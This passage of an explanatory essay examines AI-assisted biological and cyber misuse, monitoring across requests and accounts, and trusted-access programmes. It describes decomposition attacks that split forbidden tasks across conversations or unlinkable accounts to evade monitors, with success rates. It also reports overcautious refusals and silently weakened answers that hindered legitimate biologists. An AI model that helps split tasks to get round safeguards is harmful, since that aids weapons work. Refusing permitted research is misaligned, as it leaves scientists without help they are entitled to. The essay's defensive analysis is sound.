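Outside experts disagree about how alarming the five cases are. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article, Volz quotes the former Pentagon official Andrew Weber, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more careful and said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. The virologist Kristian Andersen considers many, and perhaps all, of the experiments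 to be basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*.

Wain-Hobson objects in *Anthropic Park 2* that conscientious scientists doing basic research would not hide their identity. But Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, so scientists there have to hide their location to use it, even for vaccine research. This does not explain why one researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of certain toxins vague in progress reports for a national programme. The researcher may have wanted to protect unpublished work or to conceal something worse.

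Wain-Hobson also quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, who says it isn't possible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions. His view fits the published evidence best, since Anthropic has withheld most of those details.

### What the companies cannot see

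A company can report only the misuse it detects. Anthropic's 30-day review found 35 relevant research efforts. The true number would be about 39 if the review found nine out of ten, and 350 if it found one in ten. The report does not estimate the share found. People who divide their requests carefully probably leave fewer signs, so published cases may overrepresent the careless. Anthropic's cases are also a poor guide to typical misuse because it chose the most notable and novel ones.

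Outsiders can check very little of this. Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before its release, but reviewing a report is a weaker check than examining the conversations. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries because exposure could harm people who may have done nothing wrong. This is a good reason, but without the names other scientists cannot judge the work for themselves. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it runs a programme for trusted users and argues that such programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities.

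These disclosures do not measure uplift either, because they have no comparison group. Anthropic described the help in the bird flu case as mainly clerical, so this is only an informed estimate. The virologist Marc Eloit, whom Wain-Hobson quotes, had seen no example from Anthropic of work that scientists could not have done without AI. However, he thought AI makes the methods available to more people, which increases the risk of misuse.

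Companies also cannot see what users do after they leave their platforms. OpenAI could not verify what the Russian-speaking operator did with the components. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. In the numerical model, someone could ask a different company each of the five questions and still collect all 10 units, while each company would see only one harmless answer worth 2 units.

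## Can monitoring across many requests enforce the limit?

A reviewer who read all five answers in the earlier example together would see that they add up to the whole task. A company can automate this review if it records what users ask and receive, and a wider record lets the company catch more.

| What the record covers | What connects the requests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | They follow one another | The user's other conversations |
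| One account | The same login | The user's other accounts |
| Many accounts | Similar content, timing or technical details | Requests that look like ordinary work |
| Several companies | Whatever the companies share | Open-weight models on private computers |

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested monitoring on puzzles from cyber security competitions, which they treated as forbidden for the experiment. An ordinary monitor caught nearly every attempt when an AI agent split a puzzle into steps within one conversation, but only about 20% when separate agents did the steps under different accounts. Splitting the work also let a weaker model, which could not solve any of the puzzles alone, solve 37% to 40% of them by directing stronger agents that never saw the whole task.

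### How a monitor adds up requests

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor for this problem. An ordinary classifier first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Another program converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar work. The monitor compares the embedding with existing groups of requests from all accounts, then adds the request to the closest group or starts a new one. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set total, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether to allow the latest one.

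Suppose the monitor refuses any single request that scores above 0.8 and triggers a closer review when the top five scores in a group add up to more than 1.5. Five requests that score 0.4 each would pass individually, but their total of 2.0 would trigger the review. Because the language model reads so few requests, about 99% of traffic is hardly delayed.

This method adds up suspicion, which is only a rough guide to how much help someone has received. Other monitors list the parts of a forbidden task and mark each one when the model supplies it. That is closer to a limit on total help, but the company has to know in advance which parts matter, which is much easier for familiar weapons than for new ones.

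### Keeping a record of each account

An earlier study with the same lead author, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), tested records of individual users. The researchers needed difficult questions that safety-trained models would refuse, because models freely answer most questions in existing tests of dangerous knowledge. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that weak models got wrong, that safety-trained models refused, and on which strong models willing to answer gave matching answers. About 1% passed, including 50 multiple-choice questions on biology.

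GPT-5 refused nearly all of these questions when asked directly and got 1.3% right. A small open model then split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, which raised the score to 50.6%. The small model alone did little better than guessing.

A classifier that read one request at a time could barely tell parts of forbidden questions from parts of permitted ones. Given one of each, it would rank the part from the forbidden question as more suspicious 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on examples of the same attack raised this to 76%.

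The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. The score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. Keeping the most suspicious requests also worked better than keeping the latest ones, because a record of the latest requests soon fills up with ordinary questions. But false alarms still rose considerably when forbidden questions made up a small share of a user's requests. The users were simulated, and the test assumed that the company could trace all of a person's requests to one account.

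### Finding related requests in a crowd

Questions that serve one purpose may seem unrelated. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and asks separately about security features, home printing and resale sites. Searching for similar wording would probably not connect these questions. The researchers therefore trained a small program to find earlier requests that belong to the same task, even in other conversations. A language model then reads the new request together with the closest matches.

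More context helped a lot. One of the language models recognised 52% of the requests that came from harmful tasks when it saw one earlier request, and 74% when it saw five. With five, about 91% of the requests it labelled harmful were labelled correctly, but that share would be much lower in real traffic, where harmful tasks are far rarer than in the test.

Liao and colleagues also hid the pieces among 50,000 real chatbot messages. The program's top match came from the right task 96% of the time, but only 77% of the time when the researchers added five similar-looking messages from other tasks for each piece. For harmful tasks alone, the programs they compared were right only 51% to 62% of the time under the hardest conditions. The total number of messages affected accuracy much less than whether other people were doing similar work.

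Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested their monitor on simulated traffic that mixed attacks with harmless conversations, mostly about programming.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | With a record across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
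| 100 | With a record across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The record helps, and the monitor also caught attacks up to about 30% earlier. But an attack counts as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request, so some attackers may already have received useful help. The monitor also caught fewer attacks in the larger crowd, and even that crowd contained far more attackers than a real service would.

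Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found weaknesses that the researchers used to improve it. They also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor recognised people who reused versions of the same trick under different accounts.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses no account data. One program groups requests that seem to share a harmful aim, and another is meant to stop the system from flagging honest people whose requests merely share a topic. In a test built from 3.62 million requests, the system detected more than 76% of harmful aims and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

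### When the company cannot link accounts

These results look much less encouraging when honest users ask for exactly the same help as the attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as *TwinGate*, examines this case. Suppose three accounts each request one piece of a forbidden task. They may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers elsewhere. If everything the company can observe is the same in both cases, no monitor can tell them apart, however well it understands the requests.

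The company can still protect people by blocking some requests for an essential piece, but it will block honest users too. Suppose that ten honest users want the piece that is least in demand, and that their requests are indistinguishable from the attacker's. Blocking everyone who asks for that piece stops the attacker at the cost of ten honest requests. More generally, if the attacker tries only once, the best the company can achieve is

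*attack success rate* = 1 − *B* ÷ *D*

where *B* is the average number of honest requests the company is willing to block and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop the attack for certain. If *D* is 10 and the company accepts blocking two honest requests, the attack still succeeds 80% of the time.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested this with 91 programming tasks that models refuse as a whole. The tasks split into 365 pieces, for which the researchers collected 11,393 honest requests. They allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Of the eight realistic monitors they tried, the best one within both limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. At settings that met both limits, *TwinGate* and a version of the monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues stopped no attacks.

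The researchers also tested the monitors on tasks unlike those used to tune them. They picked the best settings after seeing the results, which favours the defender, but the defender still had to give up a lot for protection.

| Honest requests for the same pieces that the monitor blocked | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 65% | 0% |

Monitoring works better if honest users come back through accounts the company recognises. An ideal monitor could then stop every first attempt while blocking only about 0.8% of honest requests, compared with 17.5% if all of them came from new accounts. But even in this favourable case, with blocked honest requests held to 1%, attackers' success rate rose to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

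The tasks were artificial, and the researchers wrote the honest requests to match the attacker's, so nobody knows how often this problem arises in practice. If one honest request in 1,000 asks for such a piece, blocking 10% of those requests affects one honest request in 10,000. A company might accept that, though people in the same professions would be blocked repeatedly. The monitor would also block few honest requests where honest users almost never ask for an essential piece.

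Even so, the argument that better reading of requests cannot solve the problem alone is convincing. Monitoring can enforce a limit on total help for someone who uses one account, and it can catch people who repeat themselves across several. To stop a patient person with a supply of unconnected accounts, the company needs other evidence or has to make new accounts harder to open, for example by requiring payment or identity checks.

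### Nine real flags among ten thousand

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are rare. If a company has a million users, 10 of them malicious, and its monitor flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones, it will flag on average 9 malicious users and about 10,000 honest ones.

*true flags* = 0.9 × 10 = 9

*false flags* = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

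About one flag in 1,100 is correct. For half to be correct, the monitor could flag at most about nine honest users in the million.

This problem can be hard to see in published tests because attacks make up so much of the test data. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) adds up suspicion scores over the turns of a conversation. It caught 534 of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, including creative writing and discussions of what AI can do. About 82% of its flags were correct, but attacks made up more than 5% of the test. With the same error rates and 10 attacks in a million conversations, it would produce about 9 true flags and 12,000 false ones.

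False alarms also accumulate for each user. At the 1.5% rate in the larger test by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, a user who had 50 harmless conversations would have about an even chance of being wrongly refused at least once, if the errors were independent.

A second check can make the workload manageable. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 8 malicious and 100 honest users remain, and a small team can review them carefully. But if the first check flags a virologist's legitimate questions, the second probably will too.

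### What happens after a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that human reviewers consider the context of automated flags because automated systems may miss intent and nuance. Reviewers can dismiss a flag, pass it on for closer review or decide that the user has broken the rules. When OpenAI decides to ban a user, it may close the account, ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes similar monitoring of biology conversations in ChatGPT agent, including contact with law enforcement in extreme cases.

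Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, where OpenAI may not know who they are. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers, the company can block the identifier that an app assigns to a single user if it sees suspicious biological or chemical activity. The app's developer must then stop that person from opening a new account, and the developer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. It blocks identifiers only when it has high confidence, but a permanent penalty is hard to justify because even a good monitor will sometimes be wrong.

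Bans also depend on recognising the person later, and the operator in Anthropic's mosquito-borne virus case was back within days.

A milder response than a ban suits uncertain flags better. For example, OpenAI can switch on stricter refusals in Astra for risky accounts, and it has also widened the context that its monitoring covers for these users. An engineer flagged by mistake loses some help but keeps the account, while a malicious user gets less help during the investigation. The company can therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban. But users who never learn about the stricter setting can't appeal it.

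### What the record costs in privacy

To enforce a limit over weeks, a company has to store users' requests for weeks, and nearly all of them come from honest people. Some will be about illnesses, legal trouble or unpublished research. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* confirms that automated systems and people monitor activity on its services, in line with its privacy policy. If staff reviewed every flag in the example above, they would read the conversations of about 10,000 honest users to find nine malicious users.

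Companies can reduce the intrusion by keeping only the most suspicious requests, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues did, and deleting them after a fixed period. Storing embeddings instead of text helps less, because the final check needs the text. Liao and colleagues present their method as a way to sort cases for review, not as a finished defence, and warn that it would need rules on consent, retention, access and auditing. The method could also harm honest users if it combined unrelated questions into an apparent plot.

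The most useful information for linking accounts, such as identity documents and payment details, is also among the most intrusive. Sun, Zhao and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible solution, which could in principle let someone prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are. Until companies use something like this, they will have to choose between collecting more information about every user and missing people who use several accounts.

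A record shared by several companies would raise the same problem on a larger scale, and none of these studies tests such a record. Companies could share descriptions of known attacks more easily than their customers' conversations, but sharing descriptions would do little against someone who asks each company one ordinary question.

### Controls that do not depend on the conversation

Some controls work even if an AI company never notices the misuse. The best known in biology is *DNA synthesis screening*. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from specialist manufacturers. Manufacturers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

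Screening also gives reviewers more time, since a manufacturer can hold a suspicious order for a day and phone the customer's institution. Laboratories usually have an address and a recognisable reason for buying, which makes false alarms easier to resolve.

Suppose monitoring stops half of the people who try to misuse a chatbot, and screening stops 80% of those who then order dangerous DNA. If the failures are unrelated, 10% get past both. Monitoring does nothing against people who use an open-weight model at home, but screening would still stop 80% of them.

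Screening is also limited because each manufacturer sees only its own orders, much as each AI company sees only its own conversations. AI may also make screening less reliable. In RAND's podcast, Steph Guerra names three main risks of AI in biology, including help with getting around biosecurity controls and the design of weapons not found in nature. Checking orders against a list of known organisms offers less protection against such designs.

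RAND therefore recommends overlapping measures, because someone can get past any one of them but will find it harder to get past them all. Some protection can also come after an attack has begun. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* argues that AI can help expert teams identify emerging threats earlier and develop countermeasures, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

Radiological weapons and explosives also require materials, which sellers and regulators can control even when the instructions are public. Cyber attacks require no comparable purchase that sellers could screen. The closest equivalents are fixing flaws quickly and limiting what an intruder can reach, which thousands of organisations each have to do for themselves.

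## Who loses by strict limits, and who is given fuller access?

People who fix software flaws or track outbreaks often want an AI system's help. But they ask about the same flaws and diseases as attackers do, so a strict limit stops them too.

During a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who were trying to use information about a pathogen. Few users could have a better reason to ask for it. The account comes from Digital Trends, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. The summary mentions no delay to the outbreak response, so the case is evidence that the restrictions hindered researchers, but only weak evidence that they harmed patients.

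The Journal reported that OpenAI executives, by contrast, were reluctant to have the models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. According to The Decoder, they told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often. This policy also had a drawback, since some people who asked about poisons got usable answers.

A refusal can hurt an honest user more than an attacker, because an attacker has good reason to keep trying, while a doctor with a patient waiting will probably give up. Digital Trends reports that Cisco researchers got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation.

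Blocking only the dangerous parts of biology would still hinder medicine, which uses them too. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the organism they want to protect people from.

### How often do honest requests fail?

Strict limits can shut biologists out of a model even when they affect few sessions overall. In June 2026, Tech Jack Solutions reported that, on Anthropic's early data, Claude Fable 5's safeguards switched users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier diverted every one of them, the average could stay below 5%, but a biologist could not use the model for work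 at all. Fable 5 was close to this at launch, when Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions.

Tech Jack Solutions adds that, until 11 June, the classifier made answers to flagged questions less effective without notifying developers. That is worse than an open refusal, because someone who doesn't know an answer has been weakened may rely on it instead of looking elsewhere.

Anthropic defends the broad block on the grounds that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In August the company reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model. Patients can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms and test results, and students can use it to learn biology. But Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design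 to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Scientists could therefore account for most of the remaining switches.

In cyber security, Anthropic estimates that users of its coding agent see about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September, than with Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this is partly because the company now lets the model look for flaws in software. The classifier's accuracy explains the rest of the drop. Fable 5.1 still diverts requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests, in which a security team tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.

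Because Anthropic sells the same model with two sets of safeguards, outsiders can estimate how much the stricter set lowers performance. On one coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the next versions scored almost the same on a test of scientific research, with 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The loss is small for a typical user, but it could be large for someone whose whole task goes to the weaker Opus 5, which scored 29% on the scientific test when Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. That test covers many sciences, so the gap in biology may be different.

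The most useful measure is the share of harmless questions that a model fails to answer. In SecureBio's test, this share rose sharply in biology with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's cyber safeguards would create "more friction than we ultimately intend".

Refusals also make it harder to measure how dangerous a model is. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on biology tests because they refuse the tasks. A reader who doesn't know this could conclude the newer model is less capable.

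### How trusted access works

The companies' main remedy is *trusted access*, in which a company checks who users are and what they do, then gives them fuller capabilities. All three leading developers now run such programmes.

If a vaccine laboratory wants help that the public version of ChatGPT refuses, it has to apply as an institution, because OpenAI admits only selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company then reviews the laboratory's governance and its biosafety and security controls. If the laboratory passes, its staff get a less restricted version of the service.

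An AI company that checks the institution doesn't have to judge each scientist. In *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says drug companies handle dangerous biological material all the time and have their own protocols, so "we can piggyback on those protocols".

Approved users have only some limits lifted. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the safeguards that obstruct professional research and development but leaves all the others in place, including those on cyber attacks. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* separates two kinds of blocked work. The first, which includes writing ransomware and stealing data on a mass scale, has almost no legitimate use, and security teams cannot get these limits lifted through the ordinary application. The second, which includes exploiting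 flaws and building attack tools, can also serve defence, and Anthropic relaxes its safeguards on this work for approved teams.

| Programme | Who can get in | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, life sciences | Selected institutions with a service agreement | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers of tools for pandemic preparedness, and government partners | Sponsorship or access |
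| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders, after a small group of testers | Astra's advanced cyber abilities |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser limits on biology |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security teams doing defensive work | The same three families of models with looser limits on cyber security |
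| Google DeepMind | Users whom the company has vetted | Advanced capabilities |

In cyber security, Astra writes most of the proof-of-concept exploits that vetted defenders request, but almost none for the public.

Vetted users usually give up some privacy in return for fuller access. Anthropic stores conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor them for misuse. However, some security customers who already had agreements that Anthropic would keep no data can use Mythos 5.2 on the same terms. Anthropic therefore cannot review these customers' requests together over several weeks, even though they have access to its most capable cyber model. It plans to replace this arrangement with one in which customers store the data, automated systems check it, and the customers' own staff normally do any human review.

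### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In autumn 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the world's first. The lab aims to use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and intends to give it trusted access to its leading Gemini models and its specialised science models.

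A national lab with access to several companies' models could compare them and test their limits, which an ordinary customer of one company cannot do. It could also give British scientists access to fuller capabilities without relying on each company's opinion of their employer, though neither of its stated aims includes vetting scientists. The funding is a weakness because, if the companies pay the full amount, two thirds of the money will come from developers whose products the lab may need to criticise.

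### Would the wrong people get in?

Credentials prove that someone is a scientist, as the people in Anthropic's five biology cases were, but they reveal little about their intentions. An institution can also be the source of the danger, as Biopreparat was, and then its own protocols offer no protection.

Trusted access can be useful even if its checks don't detect intent perfectly. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 10 of them are malicious. All 10 apply for fuller access, along with 2,000 honest scientists, and the checks turn away nine of the 10 and none of the scientists. One malicious person gets the fuller version, whereas all 10 would have it if the company gave it to everyone.

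People in the admitted group are more likely to be malicious than members of the public, at about one in 2,000 compared with one in 100,000, because attackers have a strong reason to apply. But the group is far easier to supervise. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest users would flag about 20 scientists, compared with 10,000 members of the public. The rate of wrong flags among scientists would probably be higher, since work that looks dangerous is normal in this group. Even at 10%, reviewers would have only 200 honest cases to examine, and they would know which institution to phone.

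Companies can also judge people by their conduct. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic closed the accounts in its biology cases without knowing whether the scientists meant harm, because they had combined sensitive research with attempts to conceal it. This test is reasonable for people who could have applied honestly and chose to hide instead, but much less fair to people whose country the company doesn't serve.

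Stolen accounts are a separate problem. A thief who takes over a virologist's account gets the virologist's permissions, and questions about viruses from that account will not look unusual. OpenAI partly addresses this by checking an institution's security, which makes theft harder. Narrow permissions also help, since a thief who steals a biologist's account at Anthropic still cannot use it to write exploits.

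Anthropic's plan to have customers review their own staff could work well against theft, because a laboratory manager knows what each colleague is supposed to be working on. But it would work badly against a dishonest institution, which would be reviewing itself.

### Who is left out?

A large drug company can easily document its biosafety rules and sign a service agreement, while a small laboratory may work just as carefully but have no compliance staff to prove it. Relying on existing protocols, as Amodei suggests, therefore favours institutions that are already well organised and well funded.

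Access depends even more on location. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though the company said it was working with the government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. An earlier expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving its Mythos models to defenders of important software, added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. That still leaves out most of the world, including many places where a new outbreak could begin.

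The companies argue for starting small because they can correct mistakes while few people have access, but cannot take back dangerous knowledge. People outside the programmes can still use less capable models, and Anthropic offers scientists discounts. A lab head at a university or non-profit institute can get a cheaper plan for the whole laboratory, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 of credit per project, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. But the discounts do not lift the limits on biology, so a virologist who gets one will still have professional questions sent elsewhere.

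Wanting to start small is a good reason to restrict access for a few months, but not for several years. Scientists who are denied access may hide their location, which makes honest people look suspicious, or turn to open-weight models, which no company can monitor. The hantavirus case suggests that even wealth and official status do not guarantee access, since the CDC has both. Companies could reduce the harm by approving public health institutes in many countries before an outbreak and letting them vouch for small laboratories nearby.

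### Should the companies decide?

Every programme in the table gives a private company power over which scientists can use its best tools. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the Financial Times that scientists do not agree on how much risk AI poses in biology. A company deciding how strict to be therefore has to make its own judgement about a risk that experts dispute.

Anthropic also does its own biological work. It has set up a laboratory for physical experiments near San Francisco and bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). A biotechnology firm that asks for fuller access to Mythos may therefore have to describe its plans to a possible competitor. Anthropic says it is concentrating on rare diseases and other needs that the drug industry neglects,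 and a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. There is no evidence that the company has turned away a rival to protect its own research, but it has a conflict of interest whether or not it ever does so.

Companies share control over access with governments. Anthropic developed its access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities with the US government. When access to Mythos 5 was suspended, Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations only after the government had lifted export controls and approved the move. Governments have a better claim than companies to decide who may handle dangerous technology, since they already license laboratories and exports. But a government has reasons to favour its own citizens, so its involvement may make access less fair to everyone else. The UK could offer £100 million and a research partnership, which most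 countries cannot.

A company could make its decisions easier to trust without handing them over to a government. It could publish the criteria, give every rejected applicant a reason, and let someone outside the company hear appeals. It could also keep the staff who review applications separate from those who run its own biology projects, so applicants would not have to reveal their research to a competitor.
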